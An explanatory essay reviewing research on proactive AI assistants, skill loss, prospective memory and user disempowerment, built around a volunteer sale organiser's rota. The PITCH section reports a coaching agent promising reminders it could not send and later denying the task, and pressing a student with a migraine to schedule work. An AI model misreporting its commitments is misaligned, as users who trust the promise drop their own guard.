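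| What students expected | Correct when reminders came | Correct without reminders | Thinking about the intention while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 76% | 15% | 13–16% of checks |
| A 50% chance | 75% | 21% | 30–32% |
| No reminders | None came | 24–29% | 36–45% |

Students who were sure they would get a reminder thought less about what they had to do, and when it didn't come they scored lower than students who had never expected one. The size of that gap is uncertain because each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. They probably scored lower because they had less reason to memorise the words, not because their memory was damaged. Similarly, an assistant that stops watching for replies without telling the organiser could leave her worse off than if she had no assistant. If it tells her, she can start watching again.

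The experiments cover monitoring much better than anticipation, because participants always knew there was something to remember. The organiser may never have known about the clash, so if her assistant misses it, she has nothing to remember. The delays were also short, at most 30 seconds in *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, so the experiments don't show what happens to someone who hasn't looked out for problems in two years.

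### Skill after the help is withdrawn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

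The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The AI group wasn't reliably faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an assistant's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

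Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of working.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
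| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who scored well might have done so however they worked. But the table suggests that people can delegate and still learn if they spend a few more minutes understanding the result. The organiser could do this by asking why the assistant moved one helper and not another.

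The experiment measured, immediately after the task, how well people had learned something new. It doesn't show that an organiser with ten years' experience would forget how to make a rota. It is more relevant to whoever takes over the sale next year, because that person might inherit the assistant and never make a rota.

Other recent studies provide partial support. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. People also asked for more help when it cost them less.

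*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It inferred AI use from how they practised. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. Strong programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, while others may use it to avoid practice. The study is observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the difference.

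According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's immediate work while leaving their later unaided ability unchanged or worse, depending on how the interaction is designed. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning across society, because records covering millions of users show what people produce with AI but not what they can do without it.

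None of the skill studies described here tested a proactive assistant. Shen and Tamkin used a chatbot that waited for questions, and the puzzle solvers had to request help. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people would learn even less from an agent that needs no questions, because writing a question makes them think about the problem. Some of their participants reread the instructions and reworded their questions several times. The puzzle study adds to the concern because a proactive assistant removes the effort of asking. Both points are plausible, but researchers would need to test them over months of real use.

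### When people stop forming their own view

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't consider her disempowered, because she still understands her situation and can act on her values.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her position, she is situationally disempowered, even though she could have written a better one herself.

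The researchers couldn't see a user's values in a chat, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user handing over moral judgments or personal decisions. They used AI models to screen 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and rate the relevant ones on a four-level scale from none to severe.

Severe potential was rare. For distorted beliefs, the most common kind, it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. It was rarer for value judgments and for actions, though each rate was above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Organising a rota involves both technical work and relationships, so the organiser should be more careful with the message asking a friend to give up her lunch than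 with the spreadsheet.

The study also found signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Some regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study found no actual cases of distorted value judgments.

That last result isn't very reassuring, because transcripts include only what users tell Claude. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never mention it, and someone who has absorbed Claude's values may have no regrets. A single conversation also can't show whether someone used to make such judgments herself. The study could overstate the problem too, since a user who asks Claude what to say may already have thought hard about it. The AI ratings were usually within one level of human ratings, but one level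 can separate "mild" from "moderate".

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that an assistant is leaving people's judgment intact. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper, so this finding was unfavorable to their employer. They also found that such conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't establish why.

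A proactive assistant could make this kind of dependence harder to detect. In a chat, a user who hands over her decisions has to keep asking what to say or do, and researchers can count those requests. If the assistant drafts every message before she asks, the record contains only her approvals.

### An agent that asks people to plan

A proactive assistant can also prompt people to do the thinking themselves. Abbas and colleagues tested a coaching agent called PITCH on 12 graduate students. In the morning it typically asked for their top three tasks, and in the evening it asked how those had gone. The researchers limited its messages to 30 words so that it would draw out the students' ideas rather than lecture them.

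The students did much of the planning. On average, 40.1% of their turns in morning conversations were about what they intended to do, and 22.2% of their turns in evening conversations were reflections on how the day had gone. When PITCH suggested setting aside time for homework and a presentation, one student wrote a timetable with breaks and lunch. Some resolved to change a habit, such as using their phones less. Seven of the 12 asked for advice or handed part of the planning to PITCH, for example by having it turn their tasks into a numbered list.

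An agent can steer people even if it leaves every task to them, and PITCH influenced what students planned. One version pursued a different goal each day, such as exercise or uninterrupted work. Students both accepted and refused its suggestions more often than those of the version with a fixed goal. It kept pressing a student with a migraine to schedule a focused work session.

PITCH also promised reminders that it couldn't send. One student asked for a reminder about a database course, and PITCH agreed, but the next day it said that no such task had come up. Given Dupre and Ball's experiment, this looks worse than an ordinary error, because a student who trusts the promise has less reason to remember the task herself.

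PITCH is evidence that people will plan when an agent prompts them. The study didn't test whether they planned better on their own afterwards, and it had no comparison group that planned without the agent. The students had to answer two sets of questions a day, and they left the last message unanswered in about a third of conversations. An agent that leaves the planning to the user can't save her much of the work of planning.

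An assistant could combine the two approaches for the tasks that matter most. Before showing the organiser the clash, it might ask, "Can you see any problems with Saturday?" She would practise looking for problems, and the assistant's answer would then show her what she had missed. If it also asked this about every routine task, such as arranging a parking permit, she would soon stop answering.

### Acting before a wish is formed

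An assistant that anticipates people's needs might weaken their autonomy even when it is right. People run their own lives partly by forming wishes. A person notices that something bothers her, asks herself whether it matters, and then either wants it changed or decides to live with it. If an assistant meets the need before she notices it, she does none of this. She may like the result, but she didn't choose it, and she never considered what else she might have wanted.

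Suppose the organiser struggles to staff the cash desk every year. That might lead her to ask whether the sale should take only cards, or whether she still wants to run it. If the assistant quietly staffs the desk each time, she may never consider either question.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, support part of this argument, although their subject is understanding, not autonomy. They point out that a system which anticipates needs can suggest only what it can infer from past evidence and what fits the options it already represents. It may serve the life someone has led so far very well without suggesting a different one. They also warn that acting early can remove evidence of a misunderstanding. If the assistant finds someone to staff the cash desk before anyone notices the gap, nobody learns that the organiser would rather have closed the desk.

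They propose that agents raise questions users have overlooked, with limits on when and how strongly the agents intervene. Such an agent could strengthen autonomy by letting people form wishes about things they hadn't considered. The argument therefore applies mainly to assistants that decide these things without raising them with the user.

One reply is that people have always had others anticipate their needs. A good secretary moves a meeting before her boss learns of the clash, and a husband buys a birthday card for his wife's aunt. Few people would say that the boss or the wife has lost autonomy. Nobody can decide carefully about everything, and handing off small matters leaves people more attention for the goals they have chosen.

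Dupre and Ball's experiment offers some support for this. When the researchers asked students what they were thinking about, those who were certain of a reminder were focused on the task in front of them 73–78% of the time, compared with 47–54% for those who expected none. Both groups' minds wandered to unrelated things about equally often. But the researchers had set the task, so the experiment can't show whether people use freed attention for their own goals.

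The comparison with secretaries and spouses also has limits. Delegating to a person can create dependence too. For example, a widow whose husband handled all the bills may not know which ones are due. But a spouse may get tired of solving the same problem and ask, "Why do you still do this every year?" An assistant that never tires has no such reason to ask. One advantage of the assistant is that it spares a spouse the burden of anticipation, which Daminger found fell mostly on women.

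The autonomy argument is weak when an assistant renews a parking permit and much stronger when it solves a problem that might have made someone rethink what she is doing. As with delegating ends, the main danger is that she doesn't know there was a choice. An assistant could reduce that danger by reporting the problems it keeps solving, for example, "I have found last-minute cover for the cash desk four years in a row. Do you still want a cash desk?"

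### Testing whether the work can come back

The most direct test is a week without the assistant. The organiser should choose an ordinary week before a sale, because a holiday week would be too easy. She would probably lose time at first finding passwords and the latest spreadsheet, which is part of taking the work back.

To test whether she still notices problems, she could let the assistant keep looking but save what it finds in a list that she doesn't open until Sunday. Suppose it finds 10 real needs and she finds 8, with 6 on both lists. Together they have found 12. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimate of the total:

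*total needs ≈ 10 × 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 13*

So there is probably at least one need that neither of them found. The true number may be higher, because the method assumes that each finds needs independently, while in practice both will spot the obvious ones. If she finds only 4 of a similar number of needs next year, she may be losing the habit of looking.

A planned week without reminders is easier than a sudden failure because she knows that no reminder is coming, which Dupre and Ball's students didn't know. For a harder test, she could ask a friend to switch off one alert that she can safely miss, without telling her which.

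She should also keep a list of the assistant's standing tasks. For each one, she needs to know what would happen if it stopped tomorrow and whether she could take over.

| Standing task | If it stopped tomorrow | What she needs to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the hall booking each January | No hall for the sale | The caretaker's deadline and contact details |
| Remind helpers two days before | A few might arrive late or forget | Their addresses and the current rota |
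| Find cover when someone drops out | Empty places on the day | A record of who can do what |

The hall booking is the riskiest task on this list because it comes up only once a year, so she could easily forget that the assistant does it.

The third test is whether the organiser can export the assistant's memory in a form that people and other software can read. When dots launched, users couldn't even view individual memories. If she can export it, she could give the file to a friend and ask them to draft the next rota. Any question the friend has to ask points to something missing from the file. Before sharing it, she should remove anything helpers have told her in confidence, such as the reason for a hospital visit.

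An export can preserve facts but won't keep her in practice, so she could also make one rota in four by hand. In the earlier example, a rota took her 45 minutes alone and 20 with the assistant, so this would reduce the time she saves over four rotas from 100 minutes to 75. None of the studies described here establishes how much practice is enough. If a rota starts to take her 90 minutes by hand, she should make rotas by hand more often.
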